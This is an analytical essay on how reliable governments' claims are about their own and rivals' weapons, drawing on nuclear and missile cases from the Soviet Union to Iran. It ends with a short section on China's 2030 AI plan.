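| 6 November 1947 | Soviet Union: the atom bomb is no longer a secret | Unclear | Early September 1949, debris from a Soviet test | 22 months |
| 8 August 1953 | Soviet Union: the US has lost its hydrogen bomb monopoly | Unclear, at least "shown once" to most listeners | 12 August 1953, a test | 4 days |
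| 26 November 1955 | Soviet Union: it has tested a very large bomb | Shown once | US announcement three days earlier | −3 days |
| 11 May 1998 | India: it has exploded a thermonuclear device | Shown once | None for the type of device | Still open after 28 years |
| 6 January 2016 | North Korea: it has tested a hydrogen bomb | Shown once | 3 September 2017, a blast large enough to be one | 20 months |
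| 1 January 2017 | North Korea: an ICBM is nearly ready for a test launch | Planned | 4 July 2017, a flight | 6 months |
| 3 September 2017 | North Korea: it has tested a hydrogen bomb for its ICBM | Shown once | Same day for the size of the blast, none for the design | 0 days, in part |

### The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made the 1947 claim in a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the revolution. He mocked American faith in the secret of the atom bomb and said the secret had "long ceased to exist". *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1947) reported this to Washington as a boast that the Soviet Union had the secret. Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out that Molotov had said no more than American scientists had been saying for two years.

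"The secret" could mean the physics, the design or the ability to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had the first two by 1947, partly thanks to spies, but it did not start its first plutonium production reactor until June 1948. Molotov had given a similar hint to the United Nations in 1946. In *Molotov Remembers* (1993), a book of conversations from his old age, he admitted that at the time of that speech, "We still had nothing." He denied that it was trickery, because he knew what Soviet scientists were working on, and said he had wanted to make his own people more confident.

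The first Soviet nuclear test took place on 29 August 1949. The United States got its first evidence of the test from an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska with special filters (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). President Truman (1949) announced the explosion on 23 September.

Soviet officials then strengthened the 1947 claim. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, TASS suggested that foreigners might have noticed blasting for canals and mines, and added that Molotov's words had meant the Soviet Union already had the secret. In the statement's Russian version the country "has this weapon", but in the English version it "had" the weapon in 1947. In October the new foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, made the claim explicit. *Not Bluffing About Atom* quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union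 had had atomic weapons since 1947. That date was almost two years too early, but the proof of a real bomb made it easier to believe.

Officials in Washington rejected the 1947 date, arguing that the Soviets would have needed a test, which American instruments would have detected. Their conclusion was right, but the columnist Joseph Alsop, in *Malenkov's Claim Is Warning To U.S*, dates the American detection project to 1948, too late to detect a test in 1947.

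Georgy Malenkov, who became premier after Stalin's death, made the hydrogen bomb claim in August 1953. Gascoigne's (1953) *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union* listed it first among the speech's news on foreign affairs. The next day, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) carried an assessment from the American atomic intelligence committee. The committee had detected no hydrogen bomb test and had no evidence of a high-priority programme, but judged that the Soviets could test a device at any time. It wrote that the statement "may be pure propaganda" or might reflect a stage of development short of a test. The second explanation was correct, and the Soviets carried out the test four days after the speech.

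Others reasoned that lying would be risky. Alsop wrote that if Malenkov was lying, he was a bigger fool than he looked. A source in the CIA's *Reaction (Sanitized) to Malenkov's Speech of 8 August 1953* thought the claim was true because such statements place an enormous responsibility on a government. They were right about the programme, but the same argument would have led them to believe Vyshinsky in 1949. A government that claims to have a bomb it hasn't tested runs little risk of exposure, since outsiders can't show that the bomb doesn't exist.

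The lag of four days also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. According to *The Soviets' "Joe-4" Bomb Makes its Mark*, the device released as much energy as 200,000 to 400,000 tons of TNT. Only about a fifth of that came from fusion, and American scientists worked out from the debris that the bomb had a single stage. People now usually use "hydrogen bomb" to mean a two-stage design, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage and the yield can reach millions of tons of TNT. The Soviets first tested that design on 22 November 1955, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. By this stricter definition, Malenkov's claim came true after 27 months. Washington announced the 1955 test first, and the Soviet foreign ministry confirmed it three days later, Time reported.

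### India's disputed hydrogen bomb

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran. The government's atomic energy department and defence research organisation announced yields of 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device and 12 kilotons for a fission bomb (DAE and DRDO, 1998). The third device was much smaller. They claimed two more small tests on 13 May.

India certainly carried out a nuclear test on 11 May 1998. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that the monitoring network for the test ban treaty detected the explosion automatically, although only 61 percent of its seismic stations were working. The dispute is about how big the explosion was and whether the fusion stage worked.

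Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, used records from 22 stations to estimate the day's total at no more than 15 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. The estimate from the treaty network's data was about 16 kilotons. Neither analysis found any trace of the tests on 13 May. India had announced yields of 200 to 600 tons for each of those tests, but the scientists who used the network's data calculated that any explosions that day must have been 500 times smaller than the first, or about 30 tons.

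The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which designed the devices, defended the official figures in its newsletter. BARC (1998) used a formula that links the magnitude of the surface waves, Ms, to the yield Y in kilotons:

Ms = 2.14 + 0.84 log Y

An average magnitude of 3.62 gives 58 kilotons, close to the official total. But the readings behind that average ranged from 3.4 to 3.9, which the formula converts to 32 and about 125 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the choice of formula, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that Wallace's was at the low end of those available. Douglas and colleagues (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, thought some Indian assumptions were unjustified, including one about how waves from the two largest explosions had interfered.

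Even a correct yield would not show what type of device exploded. Ray Kidder, a former American weapons designer, told the Los Angeles Times that a thermonuclear device could have produced a blast as small as Wallace estimated.

Radioactive debris can show what kind of bomb exploded, because fusion releases very energetic neutrons that leave particular isotopes in the surrounding rock. Manohar, Tomar and colleagues (1999), in *Post Shot Radioactivity Measurements on Samples Extracted from Thermonuclear Test Site*, found such isotopes in drilled samples and calculated a total yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10. Because the team worked at BARC, its result is not an independent check and is weaker evidence than the same finding from an outside laboratory would be.

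The most surprising challenge came from K. Santhanam, who had led the defence research organisation's part in the tests. In *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009), written with Ashok Parthasarathi, he argued that the fusion stage had failed. The shaft and the steel frame above it had survived, and there was no proper crater. He said that the fission bomb had yielded 25 kilotons and left a crater 25 metres wide, so a working 50-kiloton device should have left one almost 70 metres wide. He also described a meeting in late 1998 at which the national security adviser put the disputed yield to a voice vote.

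R. Chidambaram, who had headed the atomic energy commission in 1998, replied that the defence organisation's readings had anomalies and that the two bombs had exploded in different rock. According to The Hindu, he also said he could not understand which scaling law Santhanam had used. He had a point, because crater width usually grows roughly with the cube root of yield when bombs are buried in proportion to their size, so doubling the yield would widen a 25-metre crater to only about 31 metres.

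Santhanam's article looks like a statement against interest, since it damaged a project he had helped to lead. But he also argued that India had no credible deterrent without a much larger bomb, which supported the case for more testing. Rivalry between the two organisations may also have influenced him, although Arms Control Today's *Indian Scientist Triggers Debate on Testing* reported that his former chief, A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, defended the test.

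Santhanam's best argument was that eleven years later India had deployed the fission bomb but had not turned the thermonuclear device into a weapon. American analysts had also concluded that the second stage failed to ignite as planned, according to press reports cited by Arms Control Wonk (2005). The official yield is probably too high, because separate outside estimates are far below it. Whether some fusion took place is still unsettled, and a partial failure would fit most of the evidence.

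### North Korea's bombs and missiles

North Korea's first claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in January 2016, was probably false, or at best an exaggerated description of a fission bomb with some fusion fuel in it. The explosion registered magnitude 5.1, about the same as the 2013 test, and South Korean intelligence estimated its yield at 6 kilotons.

In September 2017 North Korea released photographs of Kim Jong Un with a two-lobed device, and hours later an explosion registered magnitude 6.3. In a common formula for underground tests, magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so a rise of 1.2, from 5.1 to 6.3, means about 40 times as much energy. Published estimates of the yield ranged from 50 kilotons, from South Korea, to about 250, from some outside researchers.

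A blast of that size makes the second claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because the United States exploded a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons in 1952. South Korea later detected traces of radioactive xenon but could not tell what kind of bomb had produced them. No outsider has confirmed that the device in the photographs was the one that exploded, or that it would fit on a missile.

Kim's missile claim was more accurate. On 1 January 2017 he said that preparations for an ICBM test launch had reached the final stage. President-elect Donald Trump replied on Twitter, "It won't happen!" On 4 July North Korea launched a missile that climbed to about 2,800 kilometres and landed about 930 kilometres away. David Wright, an American physicist, calculated that it could have flown about 6,700 kilometres on a flatter path, more than the 5,500-kilometre minimum range for an ICBM.

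Russia's defence ministry disputed this, reporting a height of only 535 kilometres and calling the missile medium-range. A missile that peaked at that height would have landed in about a quarter of an hour, but American, South Korean and Japanese trackers followed this one for nearly 40 minutes, so the Russian figure was almost certainly wrong.

The July flight was evidence that the capability had been "shown once", but not that it had reached any later stage. A camera in northern Japan filmed the next test, on 28 July. The missile engineer Michael Elleman thought the footage showed the re-entry vehicle, which protects the warhead from heat, breaking up. Kim declared his nuclear force complete in November, after a longer-range missile had flown once.

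### Six Russian weapons in one speech

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented six new weapons to the Russian parliament, with animations and test footage. He claimed a different stage for each. The last column gives the position at the end of 2025.

| Weapon | Claim in March 2018 | First independent confirmation | Position at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | In trial service | March 2022, after 4 years: US officials confirm its use in Ukraine | In use, and Ukraine has shot some down |
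| Avangard, a hypersonic glider | Tests finished, series production begun | November 2019, after 21 months: American arms inspectors see the system | In service in small numbers |
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | In active testing | April 2022, after 50 months: first full flight | Not in service, with at least one serious failure |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flown successfully in 2017 | October 2025, after more than 7 years: Norway confirms a launch | Still in testing, range unconfirmed |
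| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Reactor tests finished | None in public | Russia claims one run under nuclear power |
| Peresvet, a laser | Reaching the troops | None for its performance | Deployed, according to Russia |

The lags depended partly on what outsiders could see. Kinzhal may well have been in trial service in 2018, as Putin said, but outsiders got their best proof only when Russia fired it in a war. Arms inspectors saw Avangard because a treaty let them inspect it. They could confirm that it existed, but not that it could manoeuvre past missile defences.

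The most doubtful claim about a past test concerns Russia's Burevestnik missile. American officials told reporters in 2018 that the missile had crashed in all four early tests and never flown more than about 35 kilometres. In October 2025, Russia announced that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. Norway's intelligence chief confirmed the launch but not the distance.

The Sarmat missile is the clearest case of a missed deadline. After its first flight in 2022, Putin said it would be on duty by the end of that year. In September 2023 the head of the Russian space agency said it was on duty. Satellite photographs from September 2024 showed a crater about 60 metres wide where its test silo had been. In October 2025, more than two years after the space agency's announcement, Putin said the missile was not yet on duty but soon would be.

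### How outsiders dated Israel's bomb without a claim

Israel has no row in either table because it has never officially claimed a nuclear weapon. Since the 1960s it has said that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told American officials that an untested and unannounced weapon did not count as introduced. By that definition, the statement could be true both before and after Israel built a bomb.

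Outsiders had to use physical evidence to assess Israel's nuclear programme. American spy planes photographed the reactor at Dimona during its construction. In December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was a 24-megawatt research reactor for peaceful purposes. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s but saw only what their hosts showed them.

A reactor of this type produces roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so running at 24 megawatts for 300 days a year would yield about 7 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times photographs of its underground plant and said the plant separated about 40 kilograms a year. That would take a reactor of more than 130 megawatts. Either the reactor was far more powerful than Israel had said, or Vanunu's figure was too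 high. Outside estimates of the arsenal have since ranged mostly from about 80 to 200 warheads.

The date Israel first had nuclear weapons is uncertain. In 1974 American intelligence concluded that Israel had produced them, citing its uranium purchases and its investment in an expensive missile suited to nuclear warheads. The historian Avner Cohen later dated the first usable devices to May 1967, just before the Six-Day War. If he is right, a forecaster waiting for Israel to announce them would be almost sixty years late.

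### Do claims of a first test do better?

Governments were usually right when they said a weapon had just exploded or flown. Instruments abroad recorded a nuclear explosion on the day India claimed one in May 1998, and when North Korea did in 2016 and 2017. The exceptions are India's tests of 13 May, which instruments abroad did not detect, and Russia's supposedly successful test of the Burevestnik missile in 2017.

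Claims about what kind of device had been exploded were less reliable. India's claim to have tested a thermonuclear device is still disputed, and North Korea's 2016 claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb was probably false. Malenkov's claim that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb was true only under a loose definition of the term.

Claims about size and number were even less accurate. Wallace estimated the yields of both India's and Pakistan's tests at about a quarter of the announced figures. Pakistani officials claimed up to seven devices at various times, but he found evidence of only two explosions. The record on entry into service is mixed, since Avangard and Kinzhal entered service but Sarmat did not. Vyshinsky dated the Soviet bomb almost two years too early.

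This difference exists partly because foreign seismometers show whether a large nuclear test happened, but no comparable instrument shows whether a missile is reliable or a regiment is ready to fire it. Even true claims of this kind are therefore slow to confirm, so a long delay is only weak evidence that the speaker lied.

These cases can't show how often weapons claims prove true, because they were included for being famous. Suppose governments make 100 claims, of which 60 are true. If historians remember one in five true claims, because the weapons went on to matter, and one in twenty false claims, they will remember 12 true claims and 2 false ones, and the success rate will look like 86 percent. If they instead remember one in five false claims, because bluffs make good stories, and one in twenty true claims, it will look like 27 percent. The tables include claims remembered for each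 of these reasons, so it is unclear whether they make the success rate look too high or too low.

The cases are also less independent than their number suggests, because six come from a single presidential speech and three of the others from one North Korean government within two years. Most forgotten boasts were probably about weapons that never appeared. In 2013 Iran unveiled a stealth fighter, the Qaher-313, that aviation experts took for a mock-up, and no squadron is known to fly it.

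A list of claims also leaves out weapons that nobody announced. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and revealed them in 1993, after dismantling them, so even a complete list would have given no warning.

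## How accurate are governments' claims about a rival's weapons?

When a government announces that a rival is a year away from a bomb, it is usually drawing on a classified estimate by its intelligence agencies, though sometimes only loosely. The estimate includes the agencies' doubts, their disagreements and the gaps in their evidence. The estimate may be wrong, or officials may misrepresent it in public, and the two faults need different remedies.

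### The first Soviet bomb

American agencies began forecasting in 1946 when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts and a British one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, and the last column shows how many months after the test each forecast date fell.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Months too late |
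| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1946, US | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 |
| June 1947, US | January 1950 at the earliest | 4 |
| December 1947, US | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | 16 and 40 |
| July 1948, Britain | By January 1951 | 16 |
| July 1948, US | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 and 46 |
| 24 August 1949, US | The same | 10 and 46 |

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as they became more precise. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible".

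The forecast of June 1947 came closest, and its arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. American scientists started their first small reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The analysts thought the Soviets had at best a similar reactor in June 1947, and adding 31 months gives January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The two intervals are almost identical, although Steury considers American experience a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The analysts' starting date was five months too late. They also treated the American pace as the worst case, because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium.

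A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, revealed that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The plant's output was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up all the uranium that analysts thought they had, about 2,700 tons, in less than four years. The analysts trusted their estimate, which rested on prewar geological surveys, and discounted the engineer's report. Analysts who grade a claim by how well it fits what they already believe can underrate a true report.

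Some senior officials' estimates were much less accurate. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought they would never succeed.

### Which way do the errors usually go?

The Soviet bomb came sooner than American intelligence agencies expected, but most of the countries they worried about later were slower or never built one. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts by American agencies and independent experts, and found both far too pessimistic, the experts even more so. Forecasters had suspected every country that eventually built a bomb, but their dates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. American intelligence, for example, missed China's progress and expected India's first test earlier than it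 came.

Yusuf partly blames the early pessimism on a habit of asking which countries had the technology rather than which wanted a bomb. Forecasts of Soviet forces were also mostly too high, and the Air Force's missile projections were the most extreme. Between 1974 and 1986 the agencies expected at least 10 of 17 Soviet strategic weapon systems to enter service earlier than they did. In the late 1960s they forecast as many as 7,000 launchers for missile defence, but the Soviets kept about 100. Part of that gap came from a treaty the two countries signed to limit such defences, rather than from an error about Soviet technology.

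*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines American estimates of nuclear programmes country by country. When Montgomery presented the work in 2010, it covered 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he judged that the United States had overestimated the programmes of nine. His main explanation was that existing policy distorts analysis. For instance, American warnings about North Korean uranium enrichment grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations between the two countries worsened. An earlier version of the study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), also attributed overestimates mainly to policy.

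North Korea turned out to be a questionable example of an overestimate. In 2010 Montgomery doubted that it had a developed enrichment programme, but that November it showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The programme existed, though the American warnings may still have exaggerated how soon it would produce material for bombs. Without North Korea the count would be eight overestimates in 16 cases, which is a weak basis for discounting every official warning.

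Yusuf, by contrast, found no sign that the agencies had altered intelligence to please an administration. The two views are compatible if the influence is indirect. An analyst whose government treats a country as an enemy may read the worst into doubtful evidence without being told to.

Other studies are more favourable to the agencies. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) collects almost 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct, and accuracy improved sharply after the late 1950s. But these assessments were about intentions, and most countries never decide to build a bomb, so an analyst who always answered "no" would also have scored well.

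*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that clear overestimates were a minority. It also describes a serious underestimate. American and British analysts had assumed that India would keep its promise to use a Canadian-supplied reactor peacefully, but India used plutonium from that reactor for its 1974 test. A British estimate in 1969 had predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India carried out the test five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but gave little warning of the test.

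### Iraq's denial

Iraq had a record of lying about its weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than American intelligence had detected. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* later used this failure to argue for missile defences. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its banned arsenal. It kept few records and let no inspectors watch, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. When the inspectors left in December 1998, American agencies lost their best independent check.

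In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The denial was essentially true. But Saddam Hussein wanted Iran, which had fought a long war with Iraq in the 1980s, to fear that he might still have them, and his deliberate vagueness probably influenced American assessments too.

American agencies had completed their National Intelligence Estimate that October. According to Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". The estimate also concluded that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it got the uranium or plutonium from abroad, but would probably need until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented at length on the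 nuclear programme.

The CIA released a public white paper the same month, a week before Congress was to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two documents line by line.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
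| Chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Disagreement | Sets out the dissents of whole agencies | Attributes the view to "most analysts" |
| Whether Saddam would give weapons to al-Qaeda | Low confidence in any answer | Omitted |
| State of the evidence | The agencies lack specific information on many key aspects | Omitted |

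If a reader takes "we judge that" to mean an 80 percent chance and a flat statement to mean 99 percent, deleting those three words raises the odds from 4:1 to 99:1. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* shows that the paper kept one hedge about chemical weapons but moved it. This version stated as fact that Iraq had begun production, and applied "probably" only to which chemicals it was making.

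Not every change made Iraq look more dangerous, since the white paper left out a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The paper was also not simply a summary of the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate.

Politicians left out still more of the qualifications in their speeches. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In October President George W. Bush warned that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it could produce, buy or steal enough highly enriched uranium. He did not add that the agencies expected Iraq to need until at least 2007 to produce that uranium. A listener who remembered "less than a year" but forgot the condition would have expected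 a weapon more than three years earlier than the agencies' main forecast, which was itself wrong.

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested on thin evidence. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources supported it. Almost all the detail came from one of them, an Iraqi defector in Germany with the code name Curveball. American agencies had circulated almost a hundred reports based on his statements, though German intelligence had not let American officers question him. As with circular reporting, the number of reports made one man's account look corroborated. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified another of the four sources, also a defector, as a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story.

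Porter, a journalist critical of American policy on Iran, reports that CIA weapons analysts later told a presidential commission they had assumed by default that Iraq had active weapons programmes, because it had deceived inspectors before.

Iraq's denial deserved little weight. Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. The inspectors' findings deserved more weight. They returned in November 2002, visited hundreds of places and found no active programme. Suppose an analyst began with odds of nine to one that Iraq had an active programme, and thought inspectors would have a 70 percent chance of finding signs of it. Finding nothing should cut the odds to 2.7 to one, which lowers the probability from 90 percent to 73 percent. But if the analyst assumes that Iraq can hide everything, finding nothing should not change the odds,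 however long the search lasts.

The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported that a Senate committee had concluded that July that the main judgements of the October estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The white paper had therefore removed doubts from an estimate that already expressed too few.

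### Iran and the bomb that is always a year away

Benjamin Netanyahu told Israel's parliament in 1992 that Iran was three to five years from being able to build a nuclear weapon. In 2012, as prime minister, he told the UN that Iran could finish the middle stage of enrichment by the following summer and would then need only months or weeks to make enough uranium for a bomb. In June 2025 he said Iran could have a weapon within months, or perhaps a year.

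These claims refer to different milestones. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs enough highly enriched uranium, a device that will explode and, for most military purposes, a warhead that fits on a missile. Its leaders also have to decide to build the weapon. Statements from 2025 that seemed to contradict each other were often about different milestones. Several of the statements below come from TRT World's *US, Israel differ over timeline for Iran's nuclear capability* and from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which quoted people familiar with American intelligence.

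| Source of the claim, 2025 | Claim | Milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, May | Probably less than one week | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| US intelligence before the June war, according to unnamed sources | Three to six months | Uranium and a bomb |
| US intelligence in June, according to other unnamed sources | At least two to three years | A bomb that Iran has produced and deployed |
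| Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence, March | Iran is not building a bomb | Decision |
| President Donald Trump, June | "Very close" | Unclear |

The first four claims could all have been true together. Iran could have been a week from having the uranium for a bomb, months from a crude device and years from a usable missile warhead, while its leaders had not decided to build a weapon. Trump nevertheless dismissed Gabbard's statement, saying "I don't care what she said". A few days later she wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to complete one. This was compatible with her earlier statement, though it seemed to be a new forecast, because the earlier one was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon and the later one was about how long it would take after that decision.

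An estimate that a country could build a bomb "a year after a decision" can remain accurate for decades. In 1965 British intelligence judged that India could test a device 12 to 18 months after deciding to. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in 1974, so the interval was roughly right, but the estimate did not predict when the test would happen. Suppose Iran needs a year after a decision, and has a 10 percent chance of taking that decision in any given year. The chance of a bomb within two years is then only 10 percent, because the decision must come in the first year. If the annual chance rises to 30 percent, the chance of a bomb within two years also rises to 30 percent, but officials can still truthfully say that Iran is "a year away".

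The disagreements after American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 are harder to reconcile. Trump said the plants had been "obliterated". In July a Pentagon spokesman said the attack had set the programme back by one to two years. According to sources quoted by Ynet, the agencies' estimate of the time Iran needed for a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months, a delay of about half a year. The two estimates may differ partly because the Pentagon was describing the time needed to rebuild an industry, and the agencies the time needed to make one crude bomb. Destroying centrifuge halls also does not remove uranium that Iran has already enriched, and inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

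In early 2026, intelligence agencies found little sign that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or begun work on a warhead, according to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In May, the estimated time Iran would need to acquire a nuclear weapon was still nine to twelve months, while a White House spokeswoman repeated that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's facilities. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) reported the estimate, citing Reuters.

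Assessments of Iran's intentions changed that summer. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that Western officials now thought a secret Iranian weapons effort more likely than before the first strikes. In July, American intelligence assessed that the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a nuclear warhead for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). If both assessments are right, the attacks made Iran more likely to decide to build a bomb but lengthened the time it would need after that decision, so overall they could have either hastened or delayed an Iranian bomb. Both assessments reached the public through news reports, without the underlying evidence, and a government at war has an obvious interest in saying that its enemy wants a nuclear warhead.

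Thirty years of missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next prediction that a weapon is close, but they don't prove that every earlier warning was baseless. Sabotage delayed Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and the 2015 nuclear agreement limited enrichment for several years. Israel and the United States acted partly because they believed the warnings, so the warnings contributed to the delays that made them wrong.

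### Do governments exaggerate threats on purpose?

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that the debate before the Iraq war should have exposed weak claims but did not. In his account, the administration controlled the intelligence agencies, so it decided which secrets the public saw. The president also had more authority on foreign policy than his critics, the press and the opposition failed to challenge him effectively, and the September 11 attacks had left the public frightened. Most of these conditions are common when a government describes a foreign weapon. Critics can rarely inspect the evidence, and people who have seen it usually can't discuss it.

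Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. This definition excludes honest mistakes, which is mostly what the agencies' belief that Iraq had chemical weapons was, since most of the analysts and many foreign governments shared it. Cheney's claim of "no doubt" fits the definition much better, because the agencies lacked specific information on many parts of the Iraqi programme.

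Defenders of official warnings reply that governments also underestimate threats, as they did with the Soviet bomb and Iraq's programme before 1991. The CIA missed Israel's reactor at Dimona during its early construction, and other countries' agencies did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. Good Authority, a political science site, cites a report that Trump was told he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a nuclear missile that could hit an American city. North Korea flew its first ICBM within six months of his inauguration in 2017, though it has never publicly proved that its warhead would survive the flight.

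One kind of error may also do much more harm than the other. CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that some Cold War analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring "disaster and defeat", while they thought an overestimate would only waste money on defence. If ignoring a real threat does ten times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, a government should prepare whenever the probability that the threat is real exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

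A government can use that calculation to justify preparing for a threat when the probability is 9 percent, but not to justify telling the public that the probability is 90 percent. The calculation also holds only if a false alarm does little harm. In Iraq, the false alarm contributed to a war that killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

An agency's last embarrassing error may predict the direction of its next one better than any general rule. After failing to anticipate India's 1974 test, Western analysts portrayed India as keener on nuclear weapons than it was. American agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002. A forecaster who reads an official date for a rival's weapon should therefore check whether the same agency's recent estimates were too early or too late, and expect it to have overcorrected.

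## What can governments' statements about AI tell a forecaster?

Outsiders can check some official claims about AI much sooner than they could check Khrushchev's claims about missiles, because most leading Chinese developers let anyone download and test their models. But officials still have the same motives to exaggerate, and many of their statements are about plans or vaguely defined leads over rivals that no test can confirm or refute.

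### China's plan for 2030

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and for some of its AI technologies and applications to reach a "world-leading level" by 2025.

China could hardly miss the 2025 goal, because the State Council wrote in the same document that the country already led the world in speech and image recognition. By its own account, "some technologies" had reached that level eight years early. Whether China met the 2020 goal is open to dispute because nobody chose a test in advance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020, according to The Star's *White House adviser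 calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). That would mean China missed the goal, but a Chinese official could cite face recognition as evidence that China met it.

The targets for the size of the industry are easier to check. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In January 2026 a Chinese vice-minister estimated it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, so by that estimate it passed the 2030 target five years early. Chinese models were still months behind American ones, so the size of the industry is a poor guide to when China will lead.

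China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 commits officials mainly to administrative work. The science ministry had to set up an office to carry it out, and officials had to write annual plans, review progress and adjust the work as the technology changed. The State Council named no penalty for missing the goal. It would probably have published the same goal whether it expected to succeed or only hoped to, so the goal is weak evidence that China will lead by then. It is better evidence that ministries and local governments would spend money on AI.

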